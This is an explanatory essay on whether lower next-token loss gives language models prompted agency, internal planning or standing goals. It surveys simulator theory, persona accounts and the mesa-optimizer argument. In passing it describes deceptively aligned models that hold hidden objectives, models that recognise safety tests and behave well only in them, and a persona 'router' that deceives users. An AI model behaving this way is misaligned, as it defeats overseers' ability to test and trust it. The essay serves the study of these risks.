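# What Falling Next-Token Loss Does and Does Not Imply About Emerging Goals

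## Next-token loss and three meanings of "having a goal"

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers build one by adjusting the parameters of a neural network until it gives high probability to what people wrote, across trillions of words of web pages, books and code. The prediction error of these networks, called the loss, has fallen steadily as developers have made them larger and trained them on more text. Networks built this way now hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks.

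Researchers disagree about whether lowering next-token loss should produce goals, which the training procedure does not specify. Some hold that a better predictor is only a better simulator of the people and processes behind the text. Others expect that a network that predicts well enough will become an optimizer with its own objectives. Still others think the loss alone can't settle the question, because networks with equal loss can differ in how they work and in what they do in unfamiliar situations. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to people using the phrase "having a goal" for quite different properties.

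### Predicting a fixed text

Models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate the basic operation with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their example network gives probability 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The loss at this position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats (the nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). Had the text continued with "that", the loss would have been 2.53 nats. Over a text of T predicted tokens the next-token loss is the average

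L = −(1/T) Σ ln q(next token | preceding tokens),

where q is the network's probability. Training repeatedly nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers this average.

During training, a model's predictions never change the text. Jurafsky and Martin compare the procedure to a game named after Claude Shannon, in which one player guesses a hidden passage word by word and the other supplies the correct word after each miss. A bad guess loses points but doesn't change the passage. Similarly, they explain, training replaces the network's guess with the true token in the context at each step, a practice called teacher forcing. During generation, the program instead samples a token, appends it to the context and predicts again, so earlier outputs become later inputs. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) treats these as two separate modes of next-token prediction, and *Looking beyond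 the next token* (2025) describes how the mismatch can let one mistake cascade into others. The difference matters for the question of goals because pretraining on fixed text contains no episode in which an output brings about a result and earns credit for it.

The loss splits into two parts. Let p be the true probability of each possible next token in a given context. The expected loss there is

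−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q).

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text, which is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Suppose that after "The door was" the text continues with "open" 70% of the time, "closed" 20% and "locked" 10%, while a network assigns them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The entropy is 0.802 nats and the divergence is 0.085, so the expected loss is 0.887. Training can lower this loss to 0.802 at best, by reducing the divergence to zero.

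When sampled many times, a perfect predictor in this example answers "locked" one time in ten instead of always answering "open", because its task is to match the mixture, not to choose the best answer in it. The loss depends on the network only through its output probabilities, so a network that reaches 70/20/10 from memorized phrases has exactly the same loss as one that reaches it by modelling who last left the house. The loss also weights each context by how often it occurs in the text, so a situation that never occurs there contributes nothing.

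### How far the loss has to fall

The best-known description of how loss falls with scale comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E stands for the entropy of natural text. The A term is the penalty for a network of limited size and the B term the penalty for limited training, so together they correspond to the divergence above. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

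The team then built Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.083 nats and its data penalty is 0.163, for a loss of about 1.94. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens would take roughly a hundred times the computation and give a loss of about 1.81.

A drop of 0.12 nats per token adds up to about 120 nats over a 1,000-token document, which means the larger model gives the whole document a probability more than 10^50 times higher. The average does not show which tokens improved. The model might have become slightly better at every token, or it might have improved by 2.4 nats, an elevenfold rise in probability, on 50 of the tokens and stayed the same on the rest. Those 50 could be the answers to sums or the moves in a recorded negotiation. A small fall in loss can therefore come with new abilities, but we can't tell which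 ones from the loss alone.

The constants are themselves uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published plot and found that the original fit described them badly. Hoffmann's paper had rounded its exponents too coarsely, and the fitting program had stopped too early, which one of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed. The refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, the same tenfold step lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.89, a drop of 0.09 instead of 0.12. The estimated entropy of text changed by more than that drop, so claims about how close models are to the floor rest on an extrapolated constant that nobody has measured directly.

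Newer work treats the formula as one candidate among several. In one comparison, *Skaling* (2026) reports that a different formula has about half the interpolation error, 0.41 against 0.77. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter only minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

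### Base models and what developers do to them

A network trained only on next-token prediction is called a base model, and almost nobody outside research uses one. Jurafsky and Martin describe two further stages: instruction tuning, in which the network trains on commands paired with good responses, and preference alignment, in which people choose the better of two responses and training pushes the network toward it. They also list reinforcement learning for reasoning as a post-training method.

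Instruction tuning still uses the next-token loss, but on selected text. Reinforcement learning is a bigger change because it typically scores text that the model itself produced (called on-policy text), so the model's outputs affect its training. A finished assistant's behavior, however goal-directed, is therefore weak evidence about what falling next-token loss does alone.

The line between pretraining and post-training has also blurred. Textbooks describe pretraining data as scraped web text plus more carefully curated material, which already includes question-and-answer pages and other natural examples of tasks. By 2026 developers commonly add instructions with model answers, synthetic text written by earlier models, and agent trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a model using tools to finish a task. They seldom publish the proportions. A base model trained on such a mixture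 has fitted many examples of AI systems pursuing assigned goals before post-training begins, so we can't assume that results from older base models, trained mostly on human writing, apply to it.

### Prompted agency, internal planning and standing goals

*Prompted agency* is goal-directed behaviour that a model shows when the context calls for it, and that changes with the context. Given the log of an administrator repairing a web server, a capable base model continues with a sensible next command. Given a story about a burglar casing a house, it may write that the burglar looks for an unlocked window. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, shows why next-token training can teach this. A policy is a rule that maps a task and a history of observations and actions to probabilities over the next action. When a text records somebody acting, the next token may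 be part of an action, and learning to predict it trains a policy. When the text goes on to report what happened, the same loss trains the model to predict consequences. The task comes from the context. People who describe the network as a simulator and its characters as simulacra have this kind of agency in mind.

*Internal planning* is computation inside the network that represents possible later outcomes and uses them to choose the current output. For example, a model continuing the written record of a chess game might match the position to similar ones from training and output the usual move. Or it might represent several candidate moves, work out the likely replies to each, and output the move that leads to the best position. Only the second method is internal planning, though both can produce the same move.

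A *standing goal* is a preference about outcomes that persists across contexts and shapes outputs no matter which character the model is predicting. For example, a model with a standing goal of increasing the use of one company's software might slant a product comparison in the company's favour, choose the company's library when writing code, and have the villain of a short story praise the product, all without being prompted to do so.

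People often treat evidence for one of these properties as evidence for another. If low loss on records of expert work requires a model to continue them expertly, then low loss establishes prompted agency. It establishes internal planning only if no simpler computation would produce the same continuations. That condition depends on the network and its training, which the loss formula does not describe.

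Planning does not imply a standing goal. The chess model may plan for White on one line and for Black on the next, and it should predict blunders if the record shows a beginner playing. Its objective comes from the position it is given. To infer a standing goal, one must also assume that training stores a single objective in the parameters and that this objective operates everywhere. The loss penalizes such an objective wherever it would pull predictions away from the text, since every departure adds to the divergence. But the loss does not penalize an objective that affects predictions only in situations absent from the text. The idea of a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for outputs scoring well on some internal objective, raises this possibility most sharply. A standing goal also does not require planning, because a persistent tendency toward some outcome could consist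 entirely of habits.

Situational awareness is another separate property. A model has it to the extent that it knows that it is a model, how it was trained and what its present circumstances are, and can act on that knowledge. A model that recognizes a prompt as a likely safety test, and answers differently for that reason, has some situational awareness. This knowledge is not a goal, but a model with a goal could use it to tell tests from ordinary use and behave well only in tests.

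### Why goals are hard to measure

One approach uses only behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. They pick a decision, an outcome and a utility function over the outcome. For every attainable level of success, they construct the most random policy that reaches it, which assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. They then select the policy that best predicts the observed behaviour. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the number of nats by which that policy predicts better than uniform guessing.

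In the worked example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based policy predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Rescaling the utility function leaves the score unchanged, and a system that cannot affect an outcome scores zero for that outcome. The score measures evidence of purpose more than strength of purpose. In a small grid-world experiment, it fell as the target area grew, because more policies then reach the target even when they are not directed at it.

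The weak point of the method is the choice of outcome, as language models show. Any deterministic system looks maximally goal-directed when measured against its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues note that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would therefore teach us little. The investigator has to name an outcome beyond the text that the model might be steering toward, and a low score may only mean that they named the wrong one. The score also applies only to the situations sampled, whereas a standing goal by definition holds across many different contexts.

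Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Some of their counterexamples are weak. In one, a grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy; the measure gives every behaviour a score of zero there, which seems right. Their argument from granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this cheese, any cheese, an end to hunger, or to keep the cheese from somebody else, and each added condition defines another goal that fits the same behaviour. The same problem arises for a model that gives helpful answers, because being useful, pleasing the reader and continuing the text as a helpful person would are different goals that mostly produce the same words.

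Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful that goals can be found by examining a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that many different sets of weights can realize the same goal, so no single pattern in the weights identifies it. This is a good reason for caution about reading goals from weights, but it is much weaker evidence about activations, the temporary values a network computes while processing a particular input. Most interpretability research works with activations.

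Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a post-trained model from OpenAI, navigate mazes drawn in text. It reached the exit in every run where it first had to fetch a key for a locked door. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. They conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who saw only the behaviour could easily mistake that association for a desire for keys.

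They also trained probes, small classifiers that try to read information from the activations. The probes recovered a blurry map of the maze, usually placing the model and the exit within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from a faulty map rather than a failure to aim for the exit. Overall, though, the model's moves were right slightly more often in the real maze than on the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5%). The researchers attribute this gap to forcing each blurred location onto a single square. Another probe read the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing, which is faint evidence of internal planning. Altering a single layer's activations to move the exit or the model on the internal map had no effect on behaviour,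 and the researchers leave open whether the map influences the model's moves.

The prompt supplied the goal of reaching the exit, and the model had already been through post-training. The experiment therefore provides evidence about prompted agency and internal planning, but hardly any about standing goals. To find a standing goal, an experimenter would have to vary the task, the character and the setting, and look for an outcome that the model keeps favouring when nothing in the context calls for it.

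## The case that better prediction is only better simulation

The best-known argument that falling loss brings better simulation, and not goals, comes from *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. It appeared a few months before ChatGPT and drew on long sessions with GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI. Most earlier theory about advanced AI assumed that such a system would pursue a goal, partly because reinforcement learning, which trains systems to collect reward, had seemed the most likely way to build one. But the most striking progress came from text predictors, whose writing did not seem to serve any single goal.

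GPT-3 didn't fit the usual alternative either, an "oracle" built to give true answers. A base model may continue a question with a wrong answer, more questions, or the rest of a story where a character asks it, depending on what the preceding text makes likely. janus wanted a category for such systems that didn't presuppose a goal.

### The simulator and what it simulates

When a program generates text token by token, janus argues, the network acts like a law of physics. The text is the current state of a small world, and the network is the rule that makes some next states more likely than others. Conway's Game of Life is similar. Cells on a grid switch on and off by a fixed rule, and some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, though the rule itself doesn't move.

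janus calls the network the *simulator* and the characters and processes in its text *simulacra*. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the course, although those laws governed every movement of the student's pen. By the same reasoning, a wrong answer from GPT-3 shows what one character produced in one context, and a different context might produce a character who gets it right.

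On this view, goals belong to the simulacra. A scene can contain several characters with opposed aims, and those aims disappear when the scene ends. The same network would continue a story with the hero winning or with the hero's plan collapsing, whichever the preceding text made more likely. In the terms of the previous section, the simulacra have prompted agency, while the simulator has no standing goal.

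### Why prediction is neutral between goals

janus supports this picture with what the essay calls the *prediction orthogonality thesis*. An older idea, the orthogonality thesis, holds that an agent of any intelligence can have any goal. If it is also possible to predict agents, then a predictor can simulate agents who pursue any objective with any degree of skill. The predictor's own power sets a ceiling on that skill, but there is no floor.

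In a transcript of two people haggling over a used car, a good predictor should favour words that push the price down in the buyer's lines and up in the seller's. Suppose that sellers in such transcripts accept the second offer 40% of the time, and that a network with a lasting preference for low prices predicts 60%. This preference adds 0.08 nats (the KL divergence) to the network's expected loss each time the situation occurs, so training pushes against it. A network with lower loss will write a shrewder buyer where that fits the text, and a more convincing bad haggler where that fits instead.

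Predicting a text well amounts to compressing it, because a predictor with lower loss can encode the text in fewer bits. janus thinks "an agent maximizing this utility function" would be a poor way to compress everything people have written. People rarely act optimally for their own goals, and one writer's goals conflict with another's. Many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, are not anybody's action, and learning to predict them improves a model's knowledge without involving a goal. When the next token is uncertain, the loss rewards spreading probability over the options, whereas a utility maximizer has no reason to become more random when it is unsure.

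MacDermott and colleagues also pointed out that for any behaviour, there is some utility function that fits it. But a function that has to reward each token separately does not compress the behaviour. A complicated pattern can also arise without a goal. The Mandelbrot set is endlessly detailed, yet a very simple formula generates it without reference to consequences.

This argument works well against a single utility function for the whole corpus, but it does not rule out many local ones. Much text records people trying to get things, and a compact description of it might well include a reusable procedure that takes an aim from the context and works out what someone with that aim would do next. Such a procedure would be internal planning in the service of prompted agency, and the compression argument gives no reason to expect that a network lacks it.

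From these steps, janus concludes that falling loss need not make the network or the agents it simulates more optimal. Training does not optimize the network to be an agent or directly optimize for what the simulated agents want. This conclusion still allows a particular network to acquire goals for some other reason.

### What pretraining never rewards

The arguments above describe an ideal predictor. janus also argues from how real networks are trained, and this argument has probably influenced the debate more. During pretraining, the network generates no text and its predictions never change the text it learns from, so nothing in the procedure rewards preferring some outcomes over others.

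In a reply in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus frames the argument in terms of which variables causally affect the loss. In reinforcement learning, a move in a game changes the board and therefore later rewards, so training favours moves for their consequences. Theorists expect *instrumental convergence* in this setting, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful means, such as resources or protection from being switched off. During pretraining, by contrast, a language model's output affects the loss only through its accuracy at the token being predicted.

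The essay contrasts next-token predictors with generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. One such generator, trained on anime drawings, always drew characters in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw, and the generator could do better by avoiding them because it controlled which images were judged. A next-token predictor cannot steer a document toward an easier subject, so if the text contains a difficult sum, it must put a probability on the answer.

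The one exception, which janus acknowledges, is that training also rewards computations for helping with later predictions. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the computation at one position can use activations from earlier positions. Training may even sacrifice some accuracy on the current token to improve later predictions. It therefore rewards the network for preparing for the future text but not for influencing it, because only the network's internal activations, not its output, affect those predictions.

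The researcher Adam Jermyn, replying to janus, noted that a trained model could still generalize in a way that leads it to make self-fulfilling prophecies, but that training does not specifically select for this. If training does not reward a property, that is evidence against the model having it, but the evidence is weaker the more often training produces properties it never rewarded. The argument also applies only when a model learns from existing text, not to reinforcement learning on on-policy text, where training rewards the model's own samples.

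### A role-player or only the roles

Some people who accept most of this still describe the network as an odd kind of agent, one that cares only about playing its roles well. janus attributes a similar remark to the writer Gwern, an early and heavy user of GPT-3, and treats it as an extra hypothesis with its own consequences. An agent that valued accurate prediction should want text to be easier to predict, and should write predictable text when it can. It should also try to become a better predictor and resist anyone who tried to stop it predicting. An agent with almost any goal would have instrumental reasons to behave in these ways.

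janus had seen no evidence of such behaviour, and the training argument gives no reason to expect it. The essay compares the role-player to a spirit who wants physics to unfold correctly. We could add the spirit to our account of falling stones, but it would explain nothing that the laws don't explain already. After talking to Gwern, janus reported that the remark had been closer to a claim about physics itself, on which any good enough model of the world must learn some of the same optimizing computation that agents use. That is a claim about internal planning, and finding no sign of a role-player does not count against it.

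### How much agency the simulator view allows

On the simulator view, a model could still do harm, because a capable enough simulation of a dangerous person would be dangerous. janus writes that if loss keeps falling, then in the limit the model must learn every pattern that language records, including common-sense reasoning and goal-directed optimization. One could then talk with characters who behave as intelligent beings in their own right. In the essay's GPT-3 example, a desperate smuggler has to move radioactive material across a heavily guarded border. The model continues with bribes, contacts and a visa, although its training data probably contained no document describing that journey. Prompted agency should therefore grow as loss falls.

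janus makes other concessions that bear directly on standing goals. The network has no training incentive to control its own prompt, but a simulated character might try to do so if the character understood the situation. The computation behind a prediction might itself be consequentialist, with an accurate prediction as the end it serves. And the orthogonality thesis assumes that the network really has learned the prediction objective and has not picked up some other objective that agrees with it on the training text. janus lists that last point among the questions the essay leaves open, including why such an objective should form in predictive learning at all.

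### Objections to the word "simulator"

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, wrote in a review that the essay's core thesis is wrong. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, credited it with exposing what earlier speculation had missed but thought that talk of models "simulating stuff" often creates a false sense of understanding. A reply to the forum post *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* cites both to show that the framework is disputed.

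Habryka mainly objects that a simulator, properly speaking, predicts a system by stepping a model of it forward in time, and that there is little reason to think language models work this way inside. He uses the example of a hash, a short code that is easy to compute from a text and practically impossible to turn back into it. Someone who posts a hash followed by the original text had the text first and computed the hash from it. A network that must predict the text from the hash faces a problem the writer never solved, so imitating the writer's thinking would not help. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators", which Habryka cites, builds a larger argument on tasks like this one.

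Defenders answered that the essay makes no claim about the network's internals. One commenter explained that sampling from the model is the simulation, the text is its state, and the network only encodes how one state leads to the next. Zack M. Davis was willing to drop the word and speak of a "prediction objective", because he cared about the discovery that one can copy intelligence from data. He still used "simulacrum" to distinguish the ChatGPT or Claude character from the network.

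Habryka replied that this reading is too weak to predict anything. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, also steps through future positions, but calling it a simulator doesn't help us predict its play. The commenter who had offered the reading answered that AlphaZero is different because it cannot take over a partly played game of Magnus Carlsen's and imitate his style. Its training rewards good moves and removes that kind of variety. Another commenter suggested predicting a base model's output by finding the real-world process most likely to have produced the text so far and expecting what that process would write next. This rule sometimes fails, for example because no human process has the breadth of knowledge that large models have, and the commenter defended it only as a first approximation.

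The two sides largely agree about how base models behave, but they disagree about what people infer from the label "simulator". Habryka saw readers conclude from it that base models could not have situational awareness, that they could never outperform the humans they imitate, and that developers could scale them up without risk. None of these conclusions follows from a claim about text dynamics, and models have since outperformed people on many tasks.

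Another commenter objected to treating "simulator" as the true nature of these systems. We know in advance only that they are transformers trained on next-token prediction. The character of the resulting models is an empirical question, and it might differ from one model to another. The commenter worried that people would reason from "GPT is a simulator" and "simulators have this property" to "GPT has this property", when they should treat the property as a guess and test it.

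janus replied that saying nothing about the internals was a deliberate feature of the category. To the extent that a model minimizes the loss, it approaches a simulator in its behaviour, and different networks will fall short in different ways. janus also granted that a deceptively aligned model, one that predicts well in training while holding another objective that it will act on later, would not be a simulator in an important sense. In a later review, janus described the essay as mostly obvious and uncontroversial, and thought that people who found controversial claims in it had mostly misread it. These replies protect the thesis at some cost. If "simulator" describes only how a model behaves on familiar text, then calling a model a simulator cannot rule out a standing goal that would show itself somewhere else.

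### From simulated agents to the assistant persona

Later work refined the idea by examining which agents a model simulates and how it selects one. According to *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that language models trained on human text learn to model the hidden agents who produced it, and that a prompt conditions the model on a particular agent. Suppose a passage about an illness is equally likely to come from a physician or a seller of miracle cures, and the next sentence cites a clinical trial, which physicians do four times as often. The probability that the writer is a physician rises from 50% to 80%. If physicians go on to write "there is no evidence" 90% of the time and sellers 10%, a good predictor should give that phrase a probability of 74%. Inferring who is writing, and what that person believes and wants, improves its predictions.

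Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model in conversation is role-playing an agent specified by the prompt, and that this role play explains much of its apparently goal-directed behaviour. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly argued in *Janus Simulators* that ChatGPT will say it is a machine learning model if developers reward that answer, or that it is Darth Vader if they reward that one instead. The first answer is true, but in his view the model produces both in the same way.

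Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic apply this line of thought to finished assistants in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They present the idea as a synthesis of earlier work, including that of janus, Andreas and Shanahan. In their account, a network learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, drawn from real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the product behaves. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes post-training as shifting weight toward the Assistant while the other personas remain available.

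The account predicts that rewarding a response will make a model act, in other situations too, more like the sort of character who would give that response. For example, training a model to insert security flaws into code without being asked can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, which makes sense if such sabotage is evidence of a malicious character. The wider effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because complying is then evidence only of obedience.

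Some evidence from inside networks is consistent with this view. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three post-trained models play 275 roles and looked for the main directions along which their activations varied. The direction with the most variation separated fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts from evaluators and consultants, with the default Assistant near the consultants' end. The directions were nearly identical in the one base model they could compare, Gemma 2 27B. The base model was reading responses that its post-trained version had written, so the comparison shows that pretraining had taught it to distinguish such characters, but not that it would have played them unprompted. They also found that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant, and that emotional conversations can move it away from that character.

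The experiments in *Story Imprinting* (2026) fit less well. The paper fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters, 100 of which showed a helpful person giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. In other runs, it picked up arbitrary quirks from helpful characters, such as talking about bees when told not to do something. Stories about other people are not direct evidence of who the Assistant is, and hardly any character in the pretraining data would have had the bee quirk. Post-training can therefore do more than select a character the model already learned in pretraining. The results fit the broader simulator view better, since the model seems to have attached the new behaviour to helpful characters in general, including the Assistant.

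### Whether the persona accounts for all of the agency

Marks and colleagues ask whether someone who fully understood the Assistant's beliefs and goals would ever be surprised by what the system does. They describe two opposite extremes. The "shoggoth" view, named after an alien monster from horror fiction, holds that the network has its own goals, plays the Assistant only because that serves them, and might one day stop playing it. The "operating system" view, which is close to janus's, holds that the network runs the Assistant as a simulation engine would run a person inside it, and that only the Assistant has agency.

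An intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to present. If developers trained a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play Alice, a knowledgeable character who lies about them. Or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character would then be lying, but the system as a whole would reliably deceive its users. A similar mechanism could pursue user engagement by switching personas until one held the user's attention, even if no persona had engagement as a goal.

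They give two main reasons to expect that personas supply most of the agency. Post-training may largely bring out abilities that the base model already had. And a network that can already model people with all sorts of goals can easily adapt that ability to fit examples of a helpful assistant, so training is more likely to do that than to build a second source of agency from nothing. But they note that reinforcement learning has produced superhuman play at chess and Go in networks that started with no personas, and longer post-training could make agency of that kind more likely. They had not found the persona account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they say they are unsure how complete it is.

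One of their experiments compares a base model with its post-trained version. They wrote a user message in which a coin flip decides between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it strongly prefers to avoid, then had each model complete the user's sentence announcing the result. When heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water, the post-trained model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference held across 50 combinations of tasks and coin sides. The base model typically gave each side about 50%.

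Here the post-trained model was writing the user's words, so a preference had spread beyond the Assistant character. A shoggoth theorist can say that the network itself has acquired the preference. Marks and colleagues point out that the operating system view can also explain it, as the Assistant's traits leaking into other text. Under either explanation, the result is closer to a standing goal than ordinary role play is, and it appeared only after post-training. This is consistent with the claim that prediction alone does not create such preferences, but the test looked only for the Assistant's own likes and dislikes and would have missed any unrelated goal in the base model. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports another difference consistent with that claim, which is that post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognize when they are producing a text themselves.

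## The case that better prediction creates inner optimizers

The simulator view describes how a model behaves and leaves open what happens inside it. Other writers argue that, as loss falls, the network will increasingly search for good outputs, and that a network that searches may end up with an objective of its own. Their case draws on several works and has five steps:

1. Much of what people write records the results of hard thinking and leaves out the thinking.
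2. A network may therefore need more skill to predict a text than the author needed to write it. This is a claim about capability, and it supports prompted agency at most.
3. Search, which means generating options and keeping the one that scores best, is a compact and general way to get such skill.
4. Training favours compact and general solutions, so it will tend to produce networks that search. If so, falling loss brings internal planning.
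5. A search needs some objective to score its options by, and this objective may differ from accurate prediction. Only here does the argument reach standing goals.

### Predicting results without seeing the work

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and assigning probabilities to the next word of every text on the internet. He thinks the difficulty of this task clearly isn't capped by the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of the text.

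Yudkowsky's simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the two primes. Suppose someone writing the list picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8633. The predictor sees 8633 first and has to work backwards to the primes. If it can't factor the number and spreads its probability evenly over the 21 two-digit primes, its loss on the first factor is ln 21, or 3.04 nats. If it can factor the number and has learned that the smaller prime comes first, its loss is close to zero. With very large primes, multiplying stays easy while factoring becomes impractical. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT to manage it, but any progress would still lower its loss.

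Ordinary text often has the same asymmetry. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, which perhaps nobody could have worked out beforehand. Somebody may spend an hour writing a rap verse that the network has to predict on the fly. People make mistakes without effort, but a predictor has to know a person well enough to guess their next mistake. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays a character, mistakes included, without being as error-prone as the character.

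None of this gives the network a goal. A network that factors numbers when it reads such a list has no more preference about the world than a calculator. If the list's author was bad at arithmetic, the same network should predict the wrong factors. Yudkowsky also concludes that GPTs probably don't think the way humans do, since their task is different and harder, but thinking differently from humans isn't the same as having a goal.

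One commenter objected that a task's difficulty is weak evidence of what a limited system will learn from it. Human brains also work partly by predicting their sensory inputs, and doing that perfectly would require understanding everything that can be understood about the observable universe. A network with limited capacity will use it where it lowers the loss most. Predicting someone's systematic mistakes may take the least capacity if the network reproduces the process that causes them, which is close to simulation, and random mistakes may not be worth modelling. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to rebut the idea that a model trained to imitate people can't become more capable than they are, and the commenter agreed on that point. The essay therefore establishes that greater skill keeps lowering the loss beyond the human level, but not which skills a real network acquires or how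 it implements them.

### Why training might build a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the main source for the later steps and introduced the term mesa-optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because the designer, not the cap, searched for a good design. The training algorithm is an optimizer, since it searches through parameter settings. If it finds a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer.

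Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be more likely when the training tasks are very diverse, and they sketch the reason in a small model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the environment has N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Building a network that can perform x bits of search costs f(x) bits. Training has to spread the remaining bits over all N situations, whereas the network can apply its whole search to whichever situation it is in. Each situation therefore receives

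(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and training should favour the x that makes this total largest. For example, let P be 1,000, and suppose that 500 bits buy a search worth 20 bits. With 10 kinds of situation, a network without search gets 100 bits in each and a network with search gets 70. With 100 kinds, the figures are 10 and 25. In this example, search pays once there are more than 25 kinds of situation.

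They admit that the model makes questionable assumptions. For text, the worst assumption is that a policy for one situation is useless in all others. Grammar, facts and common phrases help almost everywhere, so a network using heuristics can predict text much better than the formula suggests.

A second reason is compression. Listing the turns of a maze with 10,000 forks takes up to 10,000 bits, while a program that finds a path through any maze can be much shorter. If training favors simple networks, it might find the general maze-solver even when the training data contains only one maze. Training methods seem to be biased toward simplicity, although researchers dispute what this implies about goals.

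A third reason is that the training data contains human behaviour. People often act as optimizers, so predicting them probably involves reasoning about optimization, and a network that can do that might reuse the same mechanisms for its own search. Hubinger and colleagues note that this could apply to any human-generated data, even when the task isn't explicitly about people.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* also gives reasons why search might not appear. Developers in 2019 spent far more computation on training a network than on running it, which favours finding good heuristics during training over having the network search when it runs. A limit on running time has the same effect. Training also proceeds by small improvements, so it can only reach a search algorithm if partly built versions already lower the loss, and such an algorithm may not help at all until much of it is in place.

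Text prediction meets several of the favourable conditions. The data are varied, people wrote them, and large networks have room for complicated algorithms. But a transformer has only a fixed number of layers in which to compute each prediction, which works like a limit on running time. Later positions can loosen this limit by reusing activations from earlier ones, and Hubinger and colleagues expect the ability to store intermediate results to make search more likely. However, they focus on reinforcement learning, and they offer theoretical considerations instead of examples because they expected mesa-optimization mainly in more advanced systems. Their conditions give reasons why search could be useful to a language model, but don't show that gradient descent finds it.

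Jacob Steinhardt's *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023) applies similar reasoning directly to language models, using two rules to predict what larger models will do. The first is that an ability will probably emerge if it would lower the training loss, even if current models show little of it. The second is that complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones as models grow and train on more and better data. For instance, writing out intermediate reasoning makes small models worse at some tasks, because the added text interferes with their answers, but makes large models better.

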